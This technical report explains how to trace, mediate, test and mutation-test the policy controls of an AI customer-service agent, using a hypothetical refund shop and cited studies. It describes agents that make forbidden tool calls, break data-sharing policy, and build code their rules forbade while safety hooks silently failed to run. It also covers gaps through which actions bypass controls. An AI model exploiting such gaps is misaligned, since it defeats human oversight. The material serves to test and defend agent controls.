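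*ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) proposes comparing the date each requirement last changed, taken from the software that stores the requirements, with the date its control last changed, taken from the code's history. If only one has changed, the link is suspect until somebody checks it again. This would flag R3 as soon as the managers edited it. It would miss the change from cents to dollars, because neither R2 nor C2 changed. The matrix should therefore also record the version of each tool that a control depends on, and the version of the model if the control reads the model's text.

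Schlathölter also wants broken links to stop the software from building. ReqToCode generates a small piece of code for each requirement, and developers refer to it in the control and its tests. If somebody retires the requirement, the build first produces warnings and later fails. An ordinary comment naming the requirement doesn't affect the build, so it can become wrong without warning. For example, some of Mondl and colleagues' tags point to a line number in another file, and would become wrong if somebody added a line near the top of that file. Schlathölter illustrates the method with a generic example rather than a trial on a real project. ReqToCode also wouldn't stop the build when R3 changes from 30 days to 14, since the requirement still exists.

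Other checks can catch particular changes. Mondl and colleagues' Cedar rules come with a description of their input data, so a rule that uses an undeclared field causes an error when the system loads it. This check would miss the switch from cents to dollars, because the field keeps its name. According to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyGenerateFidelityReportContent*, users can update a fidelity report when the rules change, which would help if somebody edited C3 by mistake.

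Checking every suspect link takes time, and many flags will come from harmless edits such as a spelling correction. NASA suggests that projects with small budgets put more effort into tracing their most important requirements. The shop could recheck R1 and R2 immediately after any change and check the others monthly.

Even an up-to-date link only records somebody's belief that a control works. With ReqToCode, a developer could refer to R3 in a function that does nothing, and the software would still build. The shop's 62.5% has the same weakness, because nobody has yet tested whether C3 blocks a late refund.

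## Checking that every relevant action reaches the control

C2 can only stop payments that pass through it. The shop's matrix links R2 to C2, but some large refunds might still bypass C2, even if its code is perfect.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for computer security. One is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." This includes accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If C2 fetched the list of supervisors once a day at midnight, somebody who lost the role at noon could keep approving refunds for the rest of the day.

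They also explain why people rarely notice a missing check. In normal use, hardly anyone attempts an access that the system should refuse, so a route without a check seems to work as well as one with a check.

### A grid of requirements and routes

A traceability matrix can have a single tick for each requirement, but checking that every relevant action reaches the control requires a grid with a column for each route by which the agent could violate a requirement. A route can be a tool, a channel such as email, or a data store that other people or programs read.

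An engineer should list the routes, including retries and background jobs, by checking what the agent's account can do, because the policy and the tool documentation may both be out of date. Routes the agent cannot access need no control. For each requirement, the engineer marks the relevant routes and reads the code to see whether actions on them reach the control before taking effect.

Suppose the shop's managers have now decided that a refund paid as store credit still counts as a refund, and the shop has switched the store-credit tool back on, so R1 to R4 apply to two tools. In the grid below, a dash means the route doesn't matter for that requirement.

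| Requirement | Refund tool | Store-credit tool | Chat | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Verified owner | C1 | C1 | – | – |
| R2 Approval above $200 | C2 | No control | – | – |
| R3 30-day limit | C3 | C3 | – | – |
| R4 One refund per order | C4 | C4 | – | – |
| R5 Personal data | No control (refund note) | – | C5 | No control |
| R6 No unprompted compensation | – | No control | No control | No control |
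| R7 Reasons for refusals | – | – | No control | No control |
| R8 Courtesy | – | – | No control | No control |

The developer of the store-credit tool copied the checks on the customer and the order from the refund tool. C2 wasn't among them, because it runs in the software that connects the shop to its payment company, and store credit never passes through that software. C5 checks chat replies but not emails or refund notes.

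R2 and R5 are therefore partly enforced at best, though each has a tick in the matrix. The agent could issue $5,000 in credit without approval, and C2 would still pass every test run through the refund tool. Only R1, R3 and R4 have a control on every route.

Following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would have exposed the gap in R2 sooner. Under this principle, a system refuses everything it has no explicit reason to permit, so a mistake tends to block something legitimate, and somebody complains. In a system that permits everything except what a rule forbids, a mistake tends to let something through, and normal use may never reveal it. If the shop's software had refused payments from any tool that didn't call C2, staff would have noticed the gap the first time they tried to issue credit. The same default suits the grid, where every cell for a new tool should start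 as "no control".

The code may also behave differently when it runs. *ZeroGate* (2026) recommends attempting a protected action directly from the agent's account, then switching the control off and confirming that the action cannot go ahead. Running a control in observation mode can reveal missing connections, but it can't show that the control prevents anything. *ZeroGate* also says a claim about enforcement coverage must leave out any route the control doesn't cover.

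### Microsoft's bank-support agent

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* (August 2026) describes the same kind of gap in a demonstration agent for bank support. The bank required the agent to have verified authorisation before reading or changing any customer record with a sensitive risk level, such as "VIP" or "restricted".

The bank had a deterministic, server-side gate for deposit accounts, which its developers had tested. The gate automatically covered any new VIP deposit account. But the services for loans, brokerage and client records shipped later, and none of them called the gate.

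Microsoft found the gap with ASSERT, a tool that generates test conversations from a written requirement and records every tool call the agent makes. The requirement didn't name a particular service, so the conversations covered all four. Someone writing tests for the deposit gate would probably have tested only deposit accounts.

Microsoft then compared three versions of the agent on the same 72 prompts. The original violated the requirement in 8% of cases, and a version with a stronger prompt violated it in 6%. The third version used Agent Control Specification (ACS), another Microsoft tool, to apply one rule to all four services. The rule checked a risk field that every service already attached to its records, and violations fell to 0%. None of the versions refused a legitimate request.

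If those percentages are shares of all 72 prompts, they represent about six, four and zero violations. The difference between six and four could easily be chance, so the test is weak evidence of whether the stronger prompt helped. Zero violations in 72 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The better reason to trust the shared rule is that it is deterministic and all four services reach it. Microsoft built the agent, the test cases and both tools, and it cautions that synthetic results like these don't show how common the problem is in production. For a second problem, coercive requests, Microsoft used a classifier because no data field could identify them.

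The shared rule also has a weakness, because the part that Microsoft published treats a record with no risk level as "standard", which doesn't count as sensitive. If the bank added a fifth service and its developers forgot to set the risk level, the rule would let that service's records through, much as the old gate did. Treating a missing risk level as "restricted" would be safer, because staff would soon notice the mistake when they couldn't open ordinary records.

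Microsoft says that controls for agents often end up scattered across prompts, application code, classifiers and policy engines. A developer who adds a service can then easily miss one of these controls.

A similar fault appeared in a real product in January 2026. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential despite organisations' active rules against it. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, the rules still protected inboxes but not the Sent and Drafts folders. Those folders presumably also held threads containing incoming messages, so Copilot may have been able to read some of the protected text there. Microsoft has since deployed a fix.

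### Where the control sits

A control's position limits which routes it can cover. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 kinds of route by which an agent's decision can take effect, and work out which of them a control could check from each of eight positions.

| Position of the control | Kinds of route it can always check | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway that passes requests to remote tools | 1 of 15 | The full request |
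| The agent's own permission system | 5 of 15 | The tool, its inputs and the session |
| The operating system's kernel | 13 of 15 | Files, network addresses and processes, but not which tool the agent called |

These counts come from analysis, and a real control can cover far less. Toyoda and colleagues also ran 15 test actions, which covered only four of the 15 kinds of route, and compared each control's log with a separate record from the operating system. ActPlane, the kernel-level control Zheng and colleagues built, checked 7 of the 15 actions. The eight it missed included all seven tool calls, because ActPlane had no hook for them. An action counts as checked here if it reached the control, even if the control then made the wrong decision.

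Adding a second control doesn't necessarily extend coverage. When Toyoda and colleagues put a gateway in front of an agent that already had its own permission checks, the two controls together had more information about some actions but covered no extra routes.

ActPlane did much better in Zheng and colleagues' own tests, which focused on what coding agents do to the computer they run on. They counted a recorded session as ending correctly if the agent returned to compliance after a violation or finished permitted work without wrongful interference. With ActPlane, 75.8% of sessions ended correctly, compared with 45% to 49% for three controls at the tool boundary. All the systems did about equally well when an agent broke a rule directly through a tool call, so ActPlane's advantage came mainly from cases involving indirect effects.

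Part of that advantage came from ActPlane's explanations. Zheng and colleagues also tested a version that blocked actions without telling the agent why. It detected almost as many violations as the full version but scored only 53.7% for correct outcomes. The detection rate is better evidence about mediation, because the outcome score also depends on how well the agent recovers from being blocked.

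On a separate set of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, agents without ActPlane behaved unsafely in 106. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of those, or 74%. In the other 28, the harm was in a chat message, in the contents of a file, or in a change inside another service that ActPlane's hooks didn't observe. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

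A kernel-level control would fill few of the gaps in the shop's grid. For R2, the shop would do better to move C2 into the accounting service that records both refunds and credits, and to make every payment wait for that service's decision. A tool added later would then reach C2 even if its developer forgot about C2.

The shop should also check what stops while an action waits for a supervisor. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six agent frameworks. Five had approval before an action, and in all five, a pause stopped only one branch of the agent's work while other branches continued.

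### A control that lacks the facts

An action can reach a control that doesn't have enough information to judge it. In an example from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, a user asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a colleague. One of the three files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only HR and managers may read. HR had put it there temporarily. Neither the file's name nor the tool's response shows that it's restricted, so the agent shares all three files.

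The study has 60 risky cases in eight categories and 60 similar cases where the action is permitted. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, attempted all 120, and people reviewed each of the 600 recorded runs. The agents broke the policy in nearly all the risky runs, perhaps partly because their instructions told them to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions. Putting the policy in the prompt more than halved the violations, but the agents still couldn't look up which files and people the rules applied to.

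The researchers then ran two controls on the records from the original 600 runs. One, a filter, searched the visible content for patterns such as sums of money and words about salaries. The other, Sentinel, could also look up hidden facts, such as who may read each document and whether a contact is still active.

| Control | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
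| Content filter | 122 | 182 | 5 | 68.8% |
| Sentinel | 267 | 37 | 5 | 93.0% |

Both controls received the same actions, so they would get the same mark in a grid that recorded only mediation. Sentinel's result is close to a best case, because the researchers gave it complete facts about their invented organisation. A real company's records would have gaps, so Sentinel would probably miss more. The researchers also kept the content filter deliberately simple and don't claim it matches commercial products.

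The grid therefore needs a separate mark for routes where the action reaches the control but the control lacks the facts it needs. Suppose the shop's telephone staff recorded their refunds in a different database. C4 would receive every request from the agent, but it would have no record of phone refunds, so it would allow a second refund for an order already refunded by phone.

### A control that never ran

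A control's log may contain no refusals because the control found no violations or because the software never consulted it. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) reports the second case in a tool that has coding agents rebuild existing applications under fixed rules. Hooks were supposed to enforce the rules, but when the main agent delegated work to a second agent, the software used only the main session's hooks and ignored those in the project's own folder. No error appeared, and the settings looked the same as in a run where the hooks had found no violations.

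Fawcett responded by adding a heartbeat record, a small file to which the hook writes the time and a running count each time it runs. After a later run on another developer's to-do application, the file didn't exist, which showed that the hook had never run. The agent had built a whole set of functions that no test required, which broke the rules. Fawcett describes the heartbeat as observability, not enforcement, because it reveals the problem only afterwards.

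A control may not be working even when its heartbeat is present. In the to-do run, a separate bug had left the list of protected files empty, so even a hook that ran normally would have blocked nothing. Fawcett also corrected the report in October 2026 because one of the hooks supplied with the tool had crashed on every call, and the software had let the agent continue each time. No released version enforced that hook's rule until September 22, and every block in the report came from a different hook that Fawcett used for testing. If a hook writes its heartbeat and then crashes during the check, the heartbeat count still rises even though the check never finishes.

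It is safer for a control to record each decision after making it, including decisions to allow an action. Someone can then compare those decisions with an independent record of what happened, as Toyoda and colleagues did. Suppose the shop's accounts for March show 40 refunds and credits above $200, but C2's log has decisions for only 31 of them. The other nine bypassed C2 or went through while it wasn't working. If all nine are store credits, the shop has found the gap in R2 without reading any code, though only after paying out the money.

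Toyoda and colleagues also test each control before they start measuring. They send one action that the control must refuse, and continue only when the refusal takes effect and appears in the log. The shop could do the same every morning by trying an unapproved $201 refund and an unapproved $201 credit on a test account. Currently, the refund would fail and the credit would go through. After the shop moves C2, both should fail, but these tests wouldn't show how C2 handles a refund of exactly $200 or one that a supervisor has approved.

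## Measuring how much of the policy the tests exercise

The shop's daily $201 payments test only one outcome of one control. Engineers use coverage to measure how much of a policy or control their tests exercise.

They start by listing obligations, which are the things the tests ought to exercise, such as every rule or every outcome of a rule. A test witnesses an obligation if the test's record contains evidence that this happened. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, write the calculation as:

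Cov(X, O, W) = |{ω ∈ O : W(x, ω) for some x ∈ X}| / |O|

Here X is the set of tests, O is the set of obligations, and W(x, ω) is true when test x witnesses obligation ω. Coverage is the fraction of obligations that at least one test witnesses. If there are no obligations, Kahani and Bagherzadeh set coverage to 1, so a system without any restrictions has full coverage.

### Four levels of detail

Coverage also depends on how finely the engineer divides the obligations. R2 can illustrate four levels of detail. Its control, C2, blocks a refund if the amount is above $200 and no supervisor has approved it.

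At the coarsest level, each requirement must have a test. A test in which a $50 refund goes through would satisfy this for R2, even though R2 requires nothing for a $50 refund. At the next level, each rule must apply to at least one test. The same test satisfies this for C2, because C2 checks every refund. At the third level, the tests must produce each outcome of each rule, so C2 must refuse one refund and allow another.

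Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which engineers use for aircraft software, is the most fine-grained of the four. It requires tests to show that each condition in a rule can change the decision on its own. The table uses the correct version of C2 and three faulty ones to show what this requirement adds.

| Version of C2 | $300, no approval | $100, approved | $100, no approval | $300, approved |
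|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Ignores approvals | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Ignores the amount | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| Uses "or" instead of "and" | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

The tests in the first two columns produce both outcomes, but all four versions pass them. MC/DC needs three tests:

1. A $300 refund without approval, which C2 must refuse.
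2. A $100 refund without approval, which C2 must allow. Only the amount differs from test 1, so the amount must have changed the decision.
3. A $300 refund with approval, which C2 must allow. Only the approval differs from test 1.

Each faulty version fails at least one of these. The $100 refund with approval is unnecessary because approval makes no difference at that amount.

*Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing* (Whalen, Rajan and colleagues, 2006) gives a general method for finding the test cases that modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires. The tester checks each side of an "and" while holding the other side true, and each side of an "or" while holding the other side false. A rule that joins ten conditions with "and" then needs 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024. MC/DC still misses some faults, such as a limit set at $250 instead of $200.

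Suppose the shop's only tests are an ordinary $50 refund to a verified owner and an ordinary chat reply. C1 refuses a customer who is unverified or doesn't own the order, so it needs three test cases for MC/DC. C2 also needs three. C3, C4 and C5 each have one condition, so they need two cases each.

| Obligations | Number | Witnessed by the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Each requirement has a test | 10 | 5 (50%) |
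| Each of C1 to C5 applies to a test | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| Each outcome of each control | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Each case needed for MC/DC | 12 | 5 (42%) |

The shop could truthfully report 100% rule coverage without having seen any control refuse anything.

### Coverage of access-control policies

Martin, Xie and Yu, in *Defining and Measuring Policy Coverage in Testing Access Control Policies*, measure this for XACML, a standard language for access-control policies. An XACML rule has a target, which determines the people, resources and actions the rule applies to. It can also have a condition, such as a restriction on the time of day. Martin and colleagues count a rule as hit if its target matches a request, even if the condition is false and the rule has no effect. They measure conditions separately, and a condition is fully covered only if it is true in one test and false in another.

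An example from Martin and colleagues shows why both outcomes matter. They describe a rule as denying access to three named users, but as coded it denies access to everyone except those three. One test request from any of the three would have revealed the mismatch.

Martin and colleagues generated 50 random requests for each of ten policies. The requests hit every rule in eight of the policies, and 85% and 92% of the rules in the other two. Condition coverage was lower, at 50% to 75% in the five policies that had conditions. One to seven of these requests per policy were enough to reach the same coverage, but the smaller sets detected fewer deliberately introduced faults.

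Martin and colleagues also examined requests that people had written by hand. The standard's conformance suite, which checks whether software implements XACML correctly, contains 337 distinct policies. They could use only 234 of these because their software didn't support some optional features of the language.

| Coverage by the suite's requests | Policies |
|---|---|
| Every rule and both outcomes of every condition | 24 |
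| Every rule, but half of the condition outcomes | 172 |
| Some other partial coverage | 24 |
| No rules, or no condition outcomes | 14 |

Most of the 172 policies had a single rule and received a single request, which made the rule's condition true. Of the 257 requests, 181 were permitted and only 6 were denied. The other 70 matched no rule or caused an error. These figures show what people tend to test when they don't measure coverage. They aren't a criticism of the suite, which wasn't designed to cover the policies.

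In two of the 14 policies at the bottom of the table, the rule applied, but evaluating its condition produced an error instead of true or false because the request gave the person's age twice. An engineer who looked only at rule coverage would have seen 100%.

For a conference-reviewing system, 11 handwritten requests exercised 11 of the policy's 15 rules. Martin and colleagues measured only rules because they had removed the policy's ten conditions, which needed a database. One of the four rules the requests missed was the final one, which denies anything the earlier rules haven't permitted. Its target matches every request, so it probably went unused because an earlier rule permitted each of the 11. This fail-safe default may be the most important rule in an agent's policy.

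Later work, such as *Automated Coverage-Based Testing of XACML Policies* (2018), added MC/DC and coverage of pairs of rules. Pairs are worth testing because two rules can each work correctly alone, yet one can permit a request that the other denies.

### Coverage of requirements

Tests can cover all of a control's code and still miss a requirement that the code omits. If nobody had written C3, for example, the shop's tests could run every line of its software without checking a delivery date. Whalen and colleagues therefore measured coverage of the requirements themselves.

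They used 293 requirements for a flight guidance system, which calculates how an aircraft should pitch and roll. Engineers had already translated the requirements into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The engineers had also proved that a model of the system satisfied all 293, using a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach.

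Whalen and colleagues used the model checker to write tests. For each obligation, they had it try to prove that no run of the system could witness the obligation. If a run could, the model checker returned one, and that run became the test. They did this for three kinds of obligation, then measured how much of the model each set of tests exercised.

| What the tests had to show | Tests | Decision outcomes covered in the model | MC/DC of the model |
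|---|---|---|---|
| Each requirement holds in some run | 293 | 46.4% | 0.3% |
| The situation each requirement is about occurs | 293 | 85.8% | 23.9% |
| Each condition in a requirement matters alone | 715 | 83.0% | 53.5% |

One test per requirement gave 100% requirement coverage but almost no MC/DC of the model. One requirement is that certain display cues must appear if they are off when the pilot engages the autopilot. A test in which nobody engages the autopilot satisfies this requirement without checking whether the cues appear. A $50 refund is an equally uninformative test of R2.

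Requiring the relevant situation to occur helped a lot without adding any tests, so it is probably the best first improvement for a team with little time. Each prohibition would need at least one test in which someone attempts the forbidden action.

The third set covered slightly fewer decision outcomes than the second, even though its obligations were stricter. Whalen and colleagues traced this to variables that the requirements didn't mention. The model checker could give those variables any value, and the values it generated for the second set happened to cover more outcomes. A difference of a few percentage points between two test suites can therefore be due to chance.

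Even the strictest set reached only 53.5% MC/DC, partly because many requirements referred to complicated conditions by name. "Independent mode", for example, stood for two alternative combinations of six variables. The tests had to make this condition true, but didn't have to cover the different ways it could be true. When Whalen and colleagues wrote out the definition as a separate requirement, they got 13 more tests. R1 has a similar weakness, because a test can set "verified" to yes or no and pass without running the code that decides whether a customer is verified.

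If tests cover the requirements well but cover little of the software, that can also mean a requirement is missing. In the shop's matrix, C6 rejects refunds to gift cards but corresponds to no requirement, so tests written from the policy alone might never use a gift card.

### Coverage of agent workflows

Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied the same approach in May 2026 to systems in which several agents work together. They took ten workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for developing agents, and turned each into a graph of its agents and tools. They defined four coverage criteria: every agent takes part in a test, every agent uses each tool it may use, every restriction on a tool is tested, and every agent hands work to each agent it may delegate to.

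In a small airline example, one agent receives customers, a second answers common questions and a third changes seats. Each of the two tools belongs to one agent. This example has 13 obligations: 3 agents, 2 allowed uses of a tool, 4 forbidden uses and 4 possible handovers. The ten workflows together have 403 obligations.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote a customer message for each obligation, without naming the agent or tool, and the same model ran the agents. If the record didn't contain the required evidence, the model was shown what had happened and tried again, up to five times. One obligation was to hand the customer over to a Spanish-speaking assistant. The original assistant answered the first three messages itself. The fourth asked for a reply in Spanish or to be connected to someone who could help in Spanish, and the handover took place. This shows that the handover works, but a customer who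 simply wrote in Spanish might not have triggered it.

A rule that forbids a tool call needs a different kind of evidence. If a customer asks about baggage and the question-answering agent doesn't change anyone's seat, the restriction on the seat tool has held, but nothing has tested it. The message may have given the agent no reason to call the tool, or the work may have gone to a different agent. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore count a restriction as tested only if the record contains an explicit event, such as a refusal by the software or an attempted call. Otherwise, a test suite that never mentioned seats would count as having tested every restriction on the seat tool.

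In the experiment, an attempted call to a forbidden tool counted as evidence for a restriction. The forbidden tools were stubs that recorded the attempt and returned a refusal.

| Obligation | Number | Witnessed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent uses a tool it may use | 65 | 45 (69%) |
| An agent hands work to another agent | 41 | 31 (76%) |
| An agent attempts a forbidden call | 248 | 23 (9%) |

The remaining 49 obligations required agents to take part. The paper's abstract gives different totals, reporting 54 of 75 allowed-tool obligations and 36 of 48 delegation obligations as witnessed. The numbers in the table match the results for the individual workflows and, unlike the abstract's, add up to 403.

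High coverage is good in the first two rows, but in the third row each witnessed obligation is also a violation, because an agent tried something forbidden. Some attempts came from fairly natural requests. In one workflow, a customer's request for immediate sources could lead the coordinating agent to search for them itself instead of passing the work to the search specialist.

The 9% is hard to interpret as a failure rate because one investment workflow has 132 of the 248 restrictions and produced only 6 violations. The other nine workflows had 17 violations of 116 restrictions, or 15%. The count may also be slightly too low. In the airline example, one message failed to tempt the agent it targeted, but the receiving agent attempted a different forbidden call. That workflow's official score is 0 of 4 because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted only calls by the intended agent. If they had kept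 the failed message as a test, their formula would have counted the call.

The restrictions may not have come from a written policy, either. In all ten workflows, the allowed and forbidden pairs together cover every possible combination of agent and tool, so "forbidden" seems to mean only that the developer hadn't given that tool to that agent. An agent normally can't call a tool it doesn't have, but the stubs made these calls possible. The experiment therefore shows which tools the agents would misuse if they had access, but doesn't test whether a real control would stop them. It provides no evidence about controls for the 225 restrictions that no agent tried to break.

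The misses in the first row also have several causes. In one workflow, the tests didn't witness 11 of the 24 allowed uses, often because the graph listed handovers as tools that the test software couldn't call. Without that workflow, coverage rises from 69% to 78%. The tests reached every tool in the four workflows where tools were at most one handover from the agent that receives the customer, but did worse on tools two handovers away.

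The evaluation took about 11 hours and more than 3,600 calls to the model that wrote the messages. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran it only once, with a model that is now old, so the exact rates would probably change in another run. Their method of listing obligations is more useful to the shop than the rates. For instance, it would give the store-credit tool its own obligations as soon as somebody connected the tool.

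### Requirements that hold because nothing happens

Some weaknesses are visible without running any tests. For 172 of the 887 obligations in Whalen and colleagues' strictest set, the model checker proved that no test was possible, because the condition could never affect whether its requirement held.

In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, Kupferman and Vardi use the specification "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A system in which nobody ever makes a request satisfies it vacuously, because there is no request without a grant. A model checker that reports only "true" doesn't show that the specification holds vacuously.

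Beer and colleagues at IBM devised a way to detect vacuous specifications. A specification is vacuous if some part of it could be replaced by anything and the specification would still hold. For example, in a system without requests, "every request is eventually followed by a grant" is true, and it stays true if "a grant" is replaced by "a fire alarm". To check this specification, an engineer only needs to try one replacement. Replacing the grant with something impossible leaves the claim that no request ever occurs, and if the model checker proves that claim, the original specification was vacuous.

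Beer and colleagues reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new hardware design, and that these cases always pointed to a real problem. Later experience was mixed. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues) cites studies in which engineers didn't consider every vacuous result a problem. Whalen and colleagues traced many of their vacuous results to design choices that made the system stricter than the requirement, but others revealed unnoticed weaknesses in the requirements. A vacuous rule is therefore worth investigating, though the explanation is sometimes harmless.

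### Parts of a system that no property constrains

Proofs can also succeed because the list of properties is too short. Hoskote, Kam and colleagues point out in *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking* (1999) that even exhaustive checking can miss a bug if it doesn't violate any of the verified properties. The usual idea of coverage doesn't help here, since a model checker examines every reachable state and would always score 100%.

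They solved this by defining coverage in terms of changes to the system. They start with a system that satisfies a set of properties, reverse one of its signals in one state, and check the properties again. Any property that now fails covers that state. If every property still holds, none of them constrains that signal in that state, and the checks would miss a real fault there.

Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, criticised the algorithm that Hoskote and colleagues used to calculate coverage. With that algorithm, two ways of writing the same property could receive different coverage, and a statement true of every possible system could appear to cover some states. They returned to rechecking the changed system and described two faster ways to do so, one of which reuses work across the many nearly identical versions. They also proposed a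 second kind of change, which fixes a signal at 0 or 1 everywhere instead of reversing it in one state.

Suppose an engineer at the shop has proved that a model of the refund software satisfies R1 to R4. The software sets a flag, "needs approval", on refunds above $200. If the engineer makes the flag always "no", large refunds go out without a supervisor's approval, and the proof of R2 fails. If the flag is always "yes", even a $5 refund has to wait for a supervisor, but all four proofs still succeed because R1 to R4 only forbid payments. The shop would need another property, such as "an eligible refund goes through", to detect over-blocking.

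Chockler and colleagues also argue that engineers should change only what the system controls. The shop's software controls whether the flag is set, while customers decide what to request and supervisors decide what to approve. The software must handle whatever they decide, so changing their decisions would not help engineers find missing properties.

Low coverage can mean that the properties are incomplete or that part of the system is redundant. A list of the parts that no property constrains is more useful than the percentage, because someone has to look at each part to decide which explanation applies.

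### What policy analysers detect

Some policy languages now come with tools that analyse rules without running them. The tools for Cedar, which Mondl and colleagues used on their medical-records rules, check for syntax errors, mismatches with the declared data, vacuous rules and conflicting rules. When the tools found an error, the model that wrote the rules received it and tried again, up to three times.

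An analyser of this kind can detect a rule that refuses refunds "above $200 and below $100", because no amount satisfies both conditions. It can also detect when two rules together block every refund, because one forbids refunds without approval and the other forbids refunds with approval. These checks consider all possible requests, including ones no tester would think of.

An analyser can't determine which possible requests will ever occur, because it has the rules and a description of the data, such as "the amount is a whole number", but not the systems that supply the data. Cedar also doesn't store information between requests, so a rule that depends on earlier actions needs another system to record them.

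This matters for R4, which allows one refund per order. Suppose C4 refuses a refund if the order's refund counter is 1 or more. The shop's old payment software increased the counter after each refund, but the shop replaced that software last year and no system has updated the counter since. The counter stays at 0 for every new order, however many refunds the agent pays, so C4 can never refuse a refund on these orders.

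A customer can get two refunds for the same kettle without any error appearing, even though C4 passes most of the shop's checks. The matrix links C4 to R4, both payment tools call it, and its log contains a decision for every refund. An analyser finds nothing wrong, since the counter is a whole number and can be 1. The engineer's tests create one order with the counter at 0 and another with it at 1, and C4 correctly allows a refund on the first order and refuses one on the second. These tests fully cover C4 at all four levels, including MC/DC.

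A model checker could find the fault if the engineer's model included the payment software and the counter. Counting how often each rule fires is easier. When Mondl and colleagues replayed their recorded runs, 29 rules blocked at least one action. A rule about checking allergies before prescribing medication fired three times, and three other rules fired only once. A rule that fires on real records can't be vacuous for those records, but if a rule never fires, the shop would have to find out whether it is vacuous or nobody has attempted what it forbids.

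One way to check C4 could be to search the payment records for orders with two refunds and look up their counters. A better test would have caught the problem before any customer did. In that test, the engineer pays a refund on a test order through the normal tool, leaves the counter unchanged, and requests a second refund on the same order. C4 would currently allow the second refund.

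## Breaking controls on purpose to see whether the tests notice

Tests can exercise every part of a control and still pass when the control is wrong. Mutation testing shows which faults the tests would miss. An engineer makes copies of the control, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on them. Each copy is called a mutant, and the tests kill it if at least one of them fails. If they all pass, the mutant survives, and its fault could enter the control unnoticed.

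A mutation operator is a rule for making mutants, such as "raise a limit" or "reverse a decision". Engineers usually apply each operator everywhere it fits, so "raise a limit" produces ten mutants from a control with ten limits.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original. For example, changing C4's limit on the refund counter from "1 or more" to "more than 0" makes no difference, because the counter is always a whole number. No test can kill such an equivalent mutant, so the mutation score leaves it out:

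mutation score = mutants killed / (mutants made − equivalent mutants)

No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, so somebody has to check the doubtful ones by hand or accept an error in the denominator. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that put the usual share of equivalent mutants at 5% to 20%.

The score measures how well the tests detect a broken control, not how good the control is. If the shop had a perfect C2 but no tests for it, the score would be 0%. Suppose instead that C2 wrongly asks for approval only above $2,000, and the engineer who made that mistake also wrote tests that expect a $1,500 refund to go through. Those tests could kill every mutant of C2 and score 100%, even though C2 doesn't enforce R2.

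### Why small faults

Real faults can be much larger than a changed number, so mutation testing relies on two assumptions to connect small faults with large ones. The first is that the programmer is competent. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues) assumes a programmer who understood the task, so a wrong program is at least "close" to a right one. The second is the coupling effect. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) states that tests that uncover simple errors are in many cases also effective at uncovering much more complex ones. If both assumptions hold, tests that kill small mutants should also detect most real faults.

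The first assumption is doubtful for controls that enforce a written policy, because an engineer can write excellent code for a requirement they have misread. Engineers also leave out checks. The developer of the store-credit tool never connected it to C2, so there is no check there to put a small fault into. R6 to R8 produce no mutants for the same reason. The shop's mutation score therefore measures only the tests of controls that exist.

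### Operators for policies

Five kinds of change cover many of the mistakes people make in access rules.

| Operator | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a restriction | Delete C5 | Other customers' data can appear in the chat |
| Shift a threshold | Raise C2's limit to $250 | A $225 refund goes out without approval |
| Swap a field | C1 compares the customer with the parcel's recipient, not the order's owner | Somebody who received a gift can claim the refund |
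| Reverse a decision | C4 refuses first refunds and allows later ones | Honest customers get nothing, and others get paid twice |
| Drop a precondition | C1 stops checking that the customer is verified | An impostor can claim the refund |

Most of these mutants fail open, meaning they let forbidden actions through. If C2's limit fell to $150 instead, C2 would fail closed, meaning it would block permitted actions, such as a $175 refund without approval. A test suite of only forbidden requests can't kill that mutant.

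*A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) defines eleven mutation operators for XACML, an access-control language. Eight of them make part of a policy apply always or never, as a typing mistake might. The other three reverse a rule's decision or change how the system combines the decisions of several rules or policies. Changing the combination can do a lot of damage. In one example, the first rule denies three users a certain action and the last rule permits everything. The system normally uses the first rule that applies, so it denies those users that action. If any "permit" can instead override a "deny", the system permits every request.

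Reversing a rule's decision should always change the policy's behaviour somewhere. If it doesn't, the rule is unreachable, and the equivalent mutant is evidence of a fault in the original policy.

Martin and Xie compared three ways of choosing test requests. On four small example policies, all three reached 100% rule coverage. The table adds up their results for the 416 mutants of those policies.

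| Test requests | Number | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 | 201 (48%) |
| Selected from the random ones to keep the same coverage | 17 | 158 (38%) |
| Generated to expose a reversed rule | 14 | 193 (46%) |

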